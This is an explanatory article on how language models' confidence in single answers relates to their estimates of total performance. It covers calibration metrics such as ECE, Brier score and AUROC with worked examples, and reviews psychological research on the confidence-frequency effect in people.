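# Global and item-level self-assessment in language models

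## The two kinds of self-assessment and how each is scored

Self-assessment is a language model's estimate of how likely its own answers are to be right. An item-level assessment concerns a single answer ("How sure are you of this answer?"), while a global assessment concerns a whole set ("How many of these fifty questions did you get right?"). The number of right answers in a set is the sum of the individual results, so the two assessments should be consistent. However, they can disagree, and either can be accurate while the other is poor.

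Psychologists distinguished these two kinds of self-assessment in people long before language models existed. They call them local and global judgments and study them as part of metacognition, the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) describe a student whose confidence in one test answer affects their estimate for the whole exam, which in turn affects a broader belief about their academic aptitude. The same terms appear in experimental work. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* examines how people judge their performance over a short block of trials, and *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* relates both kinds of judgment to anxiety and depression.

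For language models, item-level confidence is the probability a model gives, or implies, that one answer is correct. A global estimate is the model's single judgment of how many, or what share, of a set of items it gets right. Mean item confidence is the average of the item-level confidences over a set. A researcher computes this average, while the model states a global estimate itself, though the two are easy to confuse. The gap is mean item confidence minus the global estimate for the same items. Measured accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct when someone checks them against known answers.

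These numbers matter because people and software act on them. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that automated agents now act on model outputs that no person reads, so a confidence figure may determine whether the system acts, asks or stops. They also reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, which gave scores on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

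### Where a confidence figure comes from

The most direct method is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, either as a number ("80% sure") or a phrase ("fairly sure"). This works on almost any task, though the result is sensitive to the wording of the request. Numerical replies also cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied six models on three datasets and found that the three most frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of the replies on a scale from 0 to 100.

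A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead read token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at every step the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. On a multiple-choice question the probability of the chosen letter serves as the confidence. For a longer answer the token probabilities multiply:

p(answer | question) = p(token₁ | question) × p(token₂ | question, token₁) × …

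The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which brings the figure back to 0.95. Both versions measure the probability of one wording, but a correct answer can usually be worded in several ways. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. The model generates an answer and then receives a follow-up query about whether that answer is true. The probability of the token "true" is used as the confidence.

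In the remaining method, the researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and calculates the share of replies that agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the precision of this share depends on the number of samples. With five samples, the share for the most common answer can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

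These signals can differ for the same answer, and according to Steyvers and Peters, token probabilities tend to track correctness more closely than stated confidence does. Some figures reported as confidence are not probabilities of being correct. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audits typed decision models, which take a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option. One of these models, Jev, reports its "confidence" as (kp − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and p is the probability of the top option. With four options and a top probability of 0.70, the reported confidence is 0.60, so averaging such figures over a set of questions would make a perfectly calibrated system look underconfident by ten percentage points. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tests Jev and other models on specialty examination questions,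 avoids this problem by using the probability of the selected answer.

### Before or after the attempt

A model makes a prospective estimate before attempting the work and a retrospective one afterward. Both item-level estimates, which concern one answer, and global estimates, which concern a set, can take either form. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) shows the model a question and asks for the probability that it would answer correctly, without asking for the answer. Because a single attempt is only right or wrong, *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) compares this kind of estimate with the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same question.

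Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, collected both kinds of estimate in one sitting. People and chatbots picked the winners of American football games. After each pick they rated its chance of being right, from 50% to 100%, and after the last pick they estimated how many of their picks would be right. All of these estimates are retrospective because they followed the picks, although the games had not yet been played. If a researcher instead subtracts a forecast made before a test from confidences collected during it, the difference reflects both scope (one item or many) and the effect of having tried the questions.

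Three actions can follow from a self-assessment. Abstention is declining to answer. Deferral is handing a case to a person. Liu, Gani and colleagues' survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a clinical system that passes a question with conflicting evidence to a clinician. Escalation is handing a case to a stronger or more expensive model or process. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) studies a cascade that does this for scoring in education.

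### Overconfidence and calibration

Two imaginary models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.70 to every answer. Model B gives 0.99 to each of its seven right answers and 0.90 to each of its three wrong ones. Mean item confidence is c̄ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ and measured accuracy is ȳ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ, where n is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong.

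Overconfidence is an estimate of success minus measured accuracy, when the difference is positive. A negative difference is underconfidence. Either kind of estimate can go into the formula:

overconfidence of the items = c̄ − ȳ
overconfidence of the global estimate = G − ȳ, where G is the estimated share right

Model A's confidences add up to 7, so its implied total is exact and its overconfidence is zero. Model B's add up to 7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.90 = 9.63. Its mean item confidence is 0.963 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its overconfidence is 0.263. If Model B answers "seven" when asked for a total, its global estimate is exact and the gap is 0.263. Model B is then overconfident about the individual items but not about its total.

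Averaging signed differences can hide large errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. In Cash and colleagues' football study, 502 people predicted 60.6% of games correctly and on average estimated 58.7%, so they were underconfident by only 1.9 percentage points as a group. The average absolute difference between a person's estimate and their accuracy was 15.7 points.

Calibration is a stricter demand than an absence of overconfidence. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence c, a share c are right:

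P(right | confidence = c) = c, for every value c that the model uses

Brom stresses that calibration is a property of groups of answers, not of any single answer. Model A, which always gives 0.7 and gets 70% right, is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same case to distinguish calibration from knowing which answers are right. A model can also have zero overconfidence without being calibrated. Suppose it gives 0.9 to half its answers and 0.5 to the other half, and gets 70% right in each half. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy, but both confidence values are off by 20 percentage points. Forecasters call this weaker property calibration in the large, and *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) treats it as a separate term for overall bias.

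The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |accuracy in bin k − mean confidence in bin k|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k. Model A scores 0. For Model B the result depends on the bins. Fifteen equal bins put 0.90 and 0.99 apart, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. Five equal bins put all ten answers together, which gives |0.70 − 0.963| = 0.263, the plain overconfidence again. ECE can never fall below the absolute overconfidence of the same items, and with one bin the two coincide.

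The dependence on bins also appears in real data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted accuracy against confidence for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got very different plots with nine, ten and eleven bins. ECE is also biased upwards when there are few answers per bin, because chance deviations in either direction count as error. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that always gives 0.70 gets exactly seven out of ten questions right only about 27% of the time. Over many such sets of ten questions, its ECE would average 0.11, although its true calibration error is zero.

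### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and result, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A scores 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.210. Model B scores 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.90² = 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 that a model would get by giving 0.5 to everything. (Brom sums the squared errors over all the options of a question. With two options this doubles the figure, so published Brier scores are not always on the same scale.)

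A few lines of algebra split the score into parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets them out. Take all the answers with the same confidence cₖ. They make up a share wₖ of the set, and a share qₖ of them are right. Their average squared error is

qₖ(1 − cₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)cₖ² = cₖ² − 2cₖqₖ + qₖ

Adding and subtracting qₖ² turns the right-hand side into (cₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). The squared term vanishes only when the confidence equals the true frequency qₖ, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule: the best strategy is to report the true probability. What remains, qₖ(1 − qₖ), is error that no choice of cₖ could remove. Comparing each group's accuracy with the overall accuracy then gives

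Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum is the calibration part, which many statisticians call reliability, and a smaller value is better. The second is resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidences. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how many answers were right. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the split is exact when confidence takes a limited number of values, but not when it varies continuously.

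Both models have an uncertainty term of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. Model A's miscalibration and resolution terms are both zero. Model B's miscalibration adds 0.243 to its score, and its resolution subtracts 0.210, the maximum possible on this set. Its confidences separate correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly, but the values given to the two groups are badly wrong.

ECE has no term for resolution. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, a model can push ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Model A does this, in effect copying a good global estimate onto each item. A reader can learn the total from its ten confidences, but nothing about where the errors are.

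### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Psychologists also call it relative accuracy, metacognitive sensitivity or (a possible source of confusion with the Brier score) resolution. The common measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence: AUROC is how often the bet wins. With R right answers, W wrong ones and ties counting one half,

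AUROC = (number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × number of tied pairs) / (R × W)

Both models have 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. All of Model A's are ties, so its AUROC is 10.5/21 = 0.5, which is chance level. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the first pattern, zero ECE with an AUROC of 0.5, as a degenerate case. The rheumatology study found a pattern similar to the second in a real model named Microsoft-Decision-1, which had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331.

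AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so applying a strictly increasing function to them leaves it unchanged. The mean confidence, however, can change. If Model B's 0.99 becomes 0.60 and its 0.90 becomes 0.50, the implied total drops from 9.63 to 5.7 and overconfidence turns into underconfidence. If the two values instead become 0.97 and 0.07, the implied total is exactly 7 and the Brier score falls from 0.243 to 0.002. The AUROC is 1 in all three cases. Rescaling cannot improve Model A's discrimination, because its ten equal confidences remain equal under any function. A researcher who has some checked answers can therefore correct the overall level of confidence by rescaling, but adding missing discrimination requires new information about the individual answers.

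Rounding doesn't reverse the order of two different values, but it can make them tie. Dai and Wang found that stated confidences cluster on three numbers, so many pairs are tied and contribute only a half.

AUROC is undefined for a model that gets everything right or everything wrong, and it is unstable when there are few right or few wrong answers. The rheumatology study reports it only with at least five of each, which would exclude both Model A and Model B. AUROC also varies with skill at the task, so a rise may reflect better answers instead of better self-monitoring. Katyal and Fleming describe a correction called meta-d′, which measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It uses the same units as task performance (d′), so researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. Later studies found that this ratio can also rise when the ratings are higher overall.

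| Measure | What a researcher needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied number right | Item confidences | 7.0 | 9.63 |
| Overconfidence | A global estimate or mean item confidence, and the number right | 0 | 0.263 (items) |
| ECE, fifteen bins | Each item's confidence and result | 0 | 0.277 |
| Brier score | Each item's confidence and result | 0.210 | 0.243 |
| Calibration part | Each item's confidence and result | 0 | 0.243 |
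| Resolution part | Each item's confidence and result | 0 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | Each item's confidence and result | 0.5 | 1 |

A single global estimate can be scored only by its signed or absolute difference from measured accuracy. This requires knowing how many answers were right, but not which ones. ECE, the item-level Brier score and AUROC cannot be computed from it. Drawing on work on people, Katyal and Fleming add that when someone greatly overestimates their own memory in a single judgment, researchers cannot tell from the discrepancy whether the person lacks insight or simply tends to give high ratings. With global estimates for many sets of questions, a researcher can check whether sets estimated at 70% average 70% accuracy, and whether the model gives higher estimates for the sets on which it does better.

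### The arithmetic that ties a total to its items

Let N be the number of right answers in a set and pᵢ the probability that answer i is right. Each answer adds 1 to N or adds 0, so on average it adds pᵢ, and averages sum:

E[N] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The coherence condition is that the expected number correct equals the sum of the item probabilities. Expressed as a share of items, a coherent global estimate equals the mean item confidence, so the gap between them is zero. The condition holds whether or not errors are independent. If two answers each have a probability of 0.7 and are always right or wrong together, the number correct is 2 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The average is 1.4, the same as for two independent answers.

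Coherent estimates agree with each other but can still be inaccurate. If Model B stated a total of 9.6, it would match the model's item-level confidences but be wrong by 2.6. A stated total of 7 would be exactly right but inconsistent with those confidences. The arithmetic would then show that the total and the item-level figures cannot both be right, but only checking the answers would show that the item-level figures are wrong. Probabilities can also be incoherent within a single question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up the confidences that models gave to four mutually exclusive options, which should total 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user had supplied the answer being judged, and from 198% to 315% when the model had.

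A nonzero gap between the two estimates is evidence of incoherence only if both are based on the same information and refer to the same kind of total. "How many did you get right?" might be answered with either the expected number or the most likely number. These are nearly equal when errors are independent but can differ widely when errors are correlated. With correlated errors, certainty about the total also has to be considered separately from the total itself.

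The spread of N around its expected value depends on the items' own uncertainty and on how they vary together:

Var(N) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 × (sum of the covariances of all pairs of answers)

For ten items, each with a 0.7 probability of being correct and with independent errors, the covariances are zero and the variance of N is 10 × 0.21 = 2.1, a standard deviation of about 1.4. Suppose instead that all ten answers depend on one passage, so that they are all right if the model has read it correctly and all wrong if it hasn't. N is then 10 or 0, the variance is 100 × 0.21 = 21, and the standard deviation is about 4.6. The expected number of right answers is still 7, but the most likely number is 10 and exactly 7 can never occur. An estimate of 7 is off by 1.1 on average when the errors are independent and by 4.2 when the answers share a passage. A single set of questions with a common cause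 of error is therefore a poor test of a global estimate.

The same caution applies to judging item confidences by their sum. If Model B's stated probabilities were correct and its errors were independent, it would get seven or fewer answers right in about one set in 300, so the observed seven would be strong evidence against them. If its errors were as strongly correlated as those probabilities allow, the chance of seven or fewer right answers would be one in ten.

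Longer tests do less to cure this than one might expect. For n items with the same probability p and the same correlation ρ between any two results,

Var(N) = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With p = 0.7 and independent errors, the standard deviation of the share of correct answers falls from 4.6 percentage points on 100 questions to 1.4 on 1,000. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, it falls only from 20.9 points to 20.5.

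## Why people's estimate of a total differs from their confidence in each answer

When people judge their own test results, they usually break the coherence condition by estimating fewer correct answers than the sum of their item confidences. Psychologists call this the confidence-frequency effect or the aggregation effect. According to Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, May first reported it in a study of what students knew about psychology. The students got 72% of the questions right. Their mean item confidence was 81%, but their mean estimate of their score was 63%, so they were overconfident by nine points on the first measure and underconfident by nine on the second.

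*The confidence-frequency effect* (Fleisig and Zakay, 2014) cites a typical gap of about 15 percentage points and reviews several competing explanations. Only some of the proposed causes depend on remembering past tests, so which explanation is right affects what to expect of language models.

### The 1991 experiments

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) named the effect in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. In their first experiment, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 350 questions with two options each. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. The researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used every possible pair. The random draw matters for their theory because people who write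 general-knowledge tests tend to choose difficult or misleading questions.

After each answer, the students marked their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

On the general-knowledge questions, the students were overconfident about single answers by 13.8 points, but they underestimated their totals by only about one answer in fifty. On the city questions, their mean item confidence almost equaled their accuracy, but they underestimated their totals by about nine answers in fifty, and 71 of the 80 students gave estimates that were too low. One student estimated 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23 right answers for the six blocks of city questions, but got 40, 38, 40, 36, 35 and 32 right.

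The second experiment, with 97 new students and 210 questions about a fresh sample of cities, gave similar results. This time the researchers explicitly told the students that X% of the answers they marked X% should be right. The gap was still positive for 82 of the 97 students on the general-knowledge questions and for 83 on the city questions.

| Experiment and questions | Mean item confidence (%) | Global estimate (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
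|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 66.7 | 50.5 | 52.9 | 16.2 |
| First, cities | 70.8 | 53.2 | 71.7 | 17.6 |
| Second, general knowledge | 71.0 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 19.0 |
| Second, cities | 79.2 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 15.7 |

(The rows for the second experiment cover only the students who estimated a total after 50 questions. Others did so after 10, 5 or 2.)

The gap is nearly constant across the four rows, while the accuracy of each judgment depends on the questions. The students' good estimates on the general-knowledge questions may not show that they knew how well they had done, since someone who always answers "about half" will be nearly right on a test where people get 53% right. In the first experiment, accuracy was almost 19 points higher on the city questions than on the general-knowledge questions, but the global estimate was less than three points higher. In the second experiment,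 the estimates followed the difference better, with an increase of 11.5 points when accuracy was 17.7 points higher.

At the end of each experiment, the researchers asked participants what share of the answers they had marked 100%, 90%, and so on they thought were right. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students gave a figure below 100% for the answers they had marked as certain. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of these students said they had been certain of each answer individually but knew that a few such answers would be wrong, and could not tell which.

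### Cues for the answer, experience for the total

According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the two judgments differ because asking people how many answers they got right brings different information to mind than asking how confident they are in a single answer.

1. The person searches memory for a direct answer. Someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 answers "Bonn" with 100% confidence.
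2. If that fails, the person thinks of a wider class to which both cities belong, here the cities of Germany, and looks for a cue that goes with size in that class. A team in the top football league is one such cue. In 1988/89, when only one of two large West German cities had a team, it was the larger city in 91% of cases.
3. The person tries cues in order of reliability until one distinguishes between the two cities.
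4. The person chooses the city that the cue favors and gives the cue's reliability as the confidence. If no cue works, the person guesses and says 50%.

The question "How many of the last 50 did you get right?" is about test results instead of cities, so the relevant class, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call a reference class, is sets of test questions. The natural cue is how well the person has done on similar tests before. The estimated total can differ from the confidence in each answer because a test may be typical of one reference class and untypical of the other.

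General-knowledge tests contain more tricky questions than a random sample would. Test writers might well ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but are unlikely to ask about Berlin and Rome. A cue that works 91% of the time in the world therefore works less often on the test, and people who rely on it are too confident in each answer. They estimate their total from experience with earlier tests, which also had tricky questions, so that estimate is about right. When city pairs are drawn at random, the cues are as reliable as they are in the world, so confidence in each answer is about right, but people still expect the usual tricky test and underestimate their total.

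This theory predicts both halves of the result, including the underestimation on the city questions, which earlier theories of overconfidence did not. It also fits the interviews after the second experiment, in which students explained their confidence in each answer by cues (such as a city being in the industrial Ruhr region, where most cities are large) and never by how well they expected to do overall. In the first experiment, neither warning students about overconfidence nor offering a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne lowered their confidence in each answer.

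A further test varied the number of questions before each estimate. If people use their past test results because they cannot remember 50 separate confidences, the gap should shrink when there are only a few to remember. As predicted, the gap was smaller after runs of two questions than after runs of 50, falling from about 19 points to 7 on general knowledge and from about 16 to 3 on the cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people merely use the two response scales differently, since that difference should not depend on the length of the run. But rounding may have contributed to the drop. Two answers at 75% each have an expected total of 1.5, but the most likely total is 2, so a person who replies with the most likely whole number will give a proportionally higher estimate for a run of two than for a run of 50.

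### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky dispute two broader claims that Gigerenzer drew from this work. He argued that overconfidence disappears when researchers sample questions at random, and that biases disappear when people judge frequencies instead of single cases.

On sampling, they cite studies that also drew pairs of items at random, but with slightly harder questions, and found substantial overconfidence. They add that people are overconfident in predicting recessions, diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where no examiner picked the cases. So tricky questions can cause overconfidence about single answers, but they are not its only cause.

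Their evidence on frequencies comes mostly from other kinds of counting. For example, people estimated that four pages of text contain almost three times as many seven-letter words ending in "ing" as seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, although every word of the first kind is also of the second. In another study, one group estimated how many of 1,000 women fitting a certain description were bank tellers, and another group estimated how many were bank tellers and active feminists. The second group gave higher estimates. These results show that asking for a number does not by itself remove bias, but neither study asked people to estimate their own scores. May's students are more relevant because they did estimate their own totals, and their estimates were nine points too low. The underestimates on the city questions in 1991 support the same conclusion. According to the 1991 article,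 frequency judgments can be miscalibrated for the same reasons as confidence judgments.

Gigerenzer's explanation of the gap is closer to Kahneman and Tversky's than the tone of their dispute suggests. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish an inside view, which considers the particular case, from an outside view, which treats it as one of many similar cases, and they write that Gigerenzer's position on this issue is no different from theirs. They still disagree about whether overconfidence is an error. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that, for statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency, the probability of a single event has no meaning, so confidence in a single answer cannot violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky reply that patients have reason to complain if their surgeon claims to be 99% sure but is right only 75% of the time. The surgeon example is the better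 guide for anyone who has to act on a stated confidence.

### Evidence about the case and background rates

Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed a related explanation of why people are overconfident or underconfident about a single case. The main idea, as Tversky (1990) describes it in *Decision Under Conflict*, is that people focus on the strength of the evidence, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is, and pay too little attention to its weight, such as how credible the writer is. They are therefore overconfident when the evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfident when it is weak but has a lot of weight. In one experiment, people overestimated the probability of a hypothesis after a small sample with a lopsided result, and underestimated it after a large sample with a less extreme one. In another, they were overconfident in predicting how a person they had just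 met would play a series of games, but slightly underconfident in predicting their own play.

On this account, a person's confidence in a test answer depends on the balance of arguments for and against it, while their estimate of the total depends on a more general impression of the task's difficulty, their own knowledge and their past experience with similar problems. The account allows the two judgments to differ but does not require it, since a general impression may be too high or too low. In *Decision Under Conflict*, the final report on the same project, Tversky (1992) describes the account only as consistent with the difference between the two judgments.

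Stone, Rittmayer and colleagues (2011) tested this more directly in *Demonstrating and eliminating the aggregation effect in physical skill tasks*. In three experiments, people judged their chances of success at tossing rings, ping-pong balls or basketballs, for individual tosses and for a whole series. They were again more confident about the individual tosses. In two of the experiments, the researchers then linked a background success rate to the individual toss, and the gap disappeared. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, telling students what a confidence of X% ought to mean had made no difference. People can evidently use a background rate to judge a single case, but they need it presented as a fact about that case.

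### Guesses that people forget to count

Liberman (2004) offered a simpler explanation. A pure guess on a two-option question has a 50% chance of being right. People report 50% confidence in such an answer, but when they estimate their total, they may forget that half of their guesses will be right.

Fleisig and Zakay describe Liberman's test of this idea. One group estimated the percentage of questions they had got right, and their estimate was lower than their mean item confidence. Another group also read that the estimate should be at least 50%, because random answers would be right about half the time. Their estimate was higher than their mean item confidence.

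The reversal shows how easily a single sentence can shift a global estimate. But if people had only forgotten their lucky guesses, a reminder should have closed the gap without reversing it. The instruction also set a minimum, which may have raised estimates by itself.

In the first 1991 experiment, students marked 29% of all their answers as pure guesses. Counting every guess as wrong would lower the expected total by half of that, or 14.6 points. Over all 350 questions, mean item confidence was 70.2% and the average global estimate was 52.8%, a gap of 17.4 points. By this rough calculation, neglected guesses could account for most of the gap. Yet when the researchers asked the same students what share of the answers they had marked 50% were right, the average reply was 49.8%. The students seem to have known that about half their guesses were right, although the confidence scale in front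 of them may have suggested the figure. If neglected guesses are the cause, people fail to apply this knowledge when they estimate a total.

People's own descriptions support part of this explanation. Fleisig and Zakay gave 40 students a test of 40 two-option questions and asked them to explain in writing how they had estimated their total. Mean item confidence was 76.9%, the global estimate was 57.3% and accuracy was 70.9%. The two steps the students described most often were counting all the answers marked 100% as right and adding about half of the guesses. They tended to leave out answers with confidences in between. For example, a student who gives 100% to three answers, 50% to four and 70% to three would estimate a total of five, although the confidences add up to 7.1. The students could also recall quite accurately how often they had used each level of confidence, which is the information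 such a count requires.

This method gives estimates that are too low to fully describe what people do. In the first 1991 experiment, the answers marked 100% plus half of the guesses come to only 33% of all answers, while the students' average estimate was 52.8%. Most of them must have given some credit to the answers in between.

The same written explanations are a problem for the reference-class theory. If experience with earlier tests pulls the total below mean item confidence, the gap should be widest among people who rely on that experience. Fleisig and Zakay found a gap of 23 points among the 29 students who worked from their item confidences, but only 11 points among the 11 students who relied on something else, such as a general sense of their ability. Those 11 students estimated 68.6% on average and got 70.0% right. Fleisig and Zakay also summarize an earlier study by Griffin and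 Buehler, in which the gap was smallest among people who judged by the test's difficulty and their experience with similar tests, and largest among those who counted only the answers they were certain of. Eleven students is a small group, and people's accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable. Still, both studies suggest that much of the gap comes from miscounting.

Neglecting lucky guesses cannot be the whole explanation either, because Stone and colleagues found the same gap when people tossed basketballs and rings. A toss has no answer options to guess between, so it has no 50% chance level.

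### Random error and the limits of the scale

Some researchers attribute overconfidence to random error in people's judgments. Suppose someone knows nothing about a set of two-option questions, but stray impressions make them 60% confident in one option each time. They will choose that option and be right half the time, so they will look overconfident by ten percentage points without any systematic tendency to exaggerate. Harvey (1997) objects that these researchers use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists set out to explain.

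Random error may explain overconfidence, but it does not explain the gap. Errors that go up as often as down cancel in the mean. Errors that push item confidence upwards, as in the example, should make mean item confidence exceed accuracy. On the city questions in the first 1991 experiment, mean confidence did not exceed accuracy, yet there was still a gap of 17.6 points, entirely because people underestimated their total.

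The response scale may also contribute to the gap, since item confidence could range only from 50% to 100%, while the estimated total could be anything from 0 to 50. Keren found that the gap disappeared after excluding estimates below chance, though Fleisig and Zakay note that other experiments did not support this. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 47 of the students in their second experiment a confidence scale from 0% to 100%. These students used values below 50% for only 1.1% of their answers, and they were no less overconfident overall than the others.

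Perceptual tasks provide a further test of all these explanations. People tend to be overconfident about general knowledge but well calibrated or even underconfident about what they see and hear (Koriat, 2011), although Harvey records a dispute over whether this difference is real. If the gap between global estimates and item confidence were a by-product of overconfidence about knowledge, it might be absent in perception. *From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions* reports three experiments in which observers were again more overconfident about single decisions than about their performance over a series. The effect was specific to judgments of confidence, so a general inability to average numbers does not explain it. Observers also gave higher global estimates for sets that mixed easy and difficult items, even at equal accuracy. A similar rise in their confidence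 in the single decisions fully accounted for this. The global estimate therefore depends on the item confidences, even though it is lower than their average.

### How people build a total from single decisions

Newer research asks how people judge their overall performance when nobody tells them how they are doing. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming showed 29 people two boxes of dots for 0.3 seconds at a time and asked which box contained more. Each block of 24 trials mixed two tasks, distinguished by a color cue. Each task was either easy or hard, and people received feedback either after every answer or not at all. At the end of the block, people chose the task they thought they had done better on, knowing that a bonus depended on their performance on that task. They also rated their performance on each task from 50% to 100%.

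People got 67% right on the hard tasks and 85% on the easy ones. Feedback did not change their accuracy, but they chose tasks without feedback less often and rated themselves lower on them. When a block paired a hard task with feedback and an easy task without it, people chose the hard task more often, by 28 percentage points, even though they had done worse at it. A preference for feedback might explain the choices, but not the lower ratings.

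In a later experiment, 46 people rated their confidence after every decision on the tasks without feedback. These ratings averaged 80% for right answers and 72% for wrong ones. When both tasks in a block lacked feedback, people tended to choose the one where their average confidence had been higher. Adding differences in accuracy and speed to confidence did not improve predictions of these choices. People whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently were also better at picking the easier task (correlation 0.35).

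Rouault, Dayan and Fleming describe this process with a two-level learning model. The lower level makes a decision about the dots and produces a confidence in it. The upper level assigns a probability to each possible success rate for the task and updates these probabilities after every trial, using confidence as evidence when there is no feedback. Confidence is less certain evidence than feedback, so the range of likely success rates narrows a little more slowly without feedback. In simulations, the model gave higher estimates for easy tasks and for tasks with feedback, as people did. But people preferred the tasks with feedback more strongly than the model predicted, and the researchers had at most 30 choices per person, too few to decide between competing models.

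A simplified version of such updating shows what it can and cannot explain. Suppose that a person begins each task as if they had already seen one success and one failure, which amounts to an initial estimate of 50%. After n trials the estimate is

estimate = (1 + S) / (2 + n)

where S is the number of right answers if there is feedback, and the sum of the confidences if there is none. With a confidence of 0.80 on each of 12 trials, the estimate is 10.6/14, or 0.76. The total falls short of mean item confidence because the initial estimate of 50% still carries some weight. This shortfall should shrink as trials accumulate: it is 15 points after two trials and about one point after 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues found the opposite, a small gap for runs of two and a large one for runs of 50. A cautious starting point therefore cannot be the main reason for the gap on knowledge tests, at least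 if people start afresh with each run.

In *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain*, Rouault and Fleming (2020) repeated the two-task design with 41 people and no feedback. Accuracy was 88% on the easy tasks and 72% on the hard ones, and people chose the easy task in 64% of blocks. The researchers estimated confidence from each person's behavior in a separate session instead of asking for ratings in the scanner. These estimates predicted people's choices better than accuracy or speed did. The scans suggest that the brain keeps judgments about a whole task partly separate from confidence in a single decision. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, was higher during tasks that people went on to choose, whatever their confidence on the individual trial. Activity in two other regions tracked confidence in the single decision, but to a different extent for chosen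 and rejected tasks.

*Global visual confidence* (Lee, de Gardelle and Mamassian, 2021) examined how people combine their confidence in several judgments. Observers judged the tilt of striped patterns in two sets of one, two, four or eight, then chose the set in which they had more confidence. People chose the easier set more reliably when the sets were larger, which they could not have done by remembering only one pattern from each. Among the 20 people who judged every pattern before choosing, a simple average of the individual confidences explained the choices better than the highest or the lowest confidence did. The averaging was not perfect, because the speed of recent responses influenced the choices more than the speed of earlier ones. In another experiment, 50 people chose a set after seeing the patterns but before judging any of them. Overall, they chose the easier set about as reliably,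 but larger sets helped them less.

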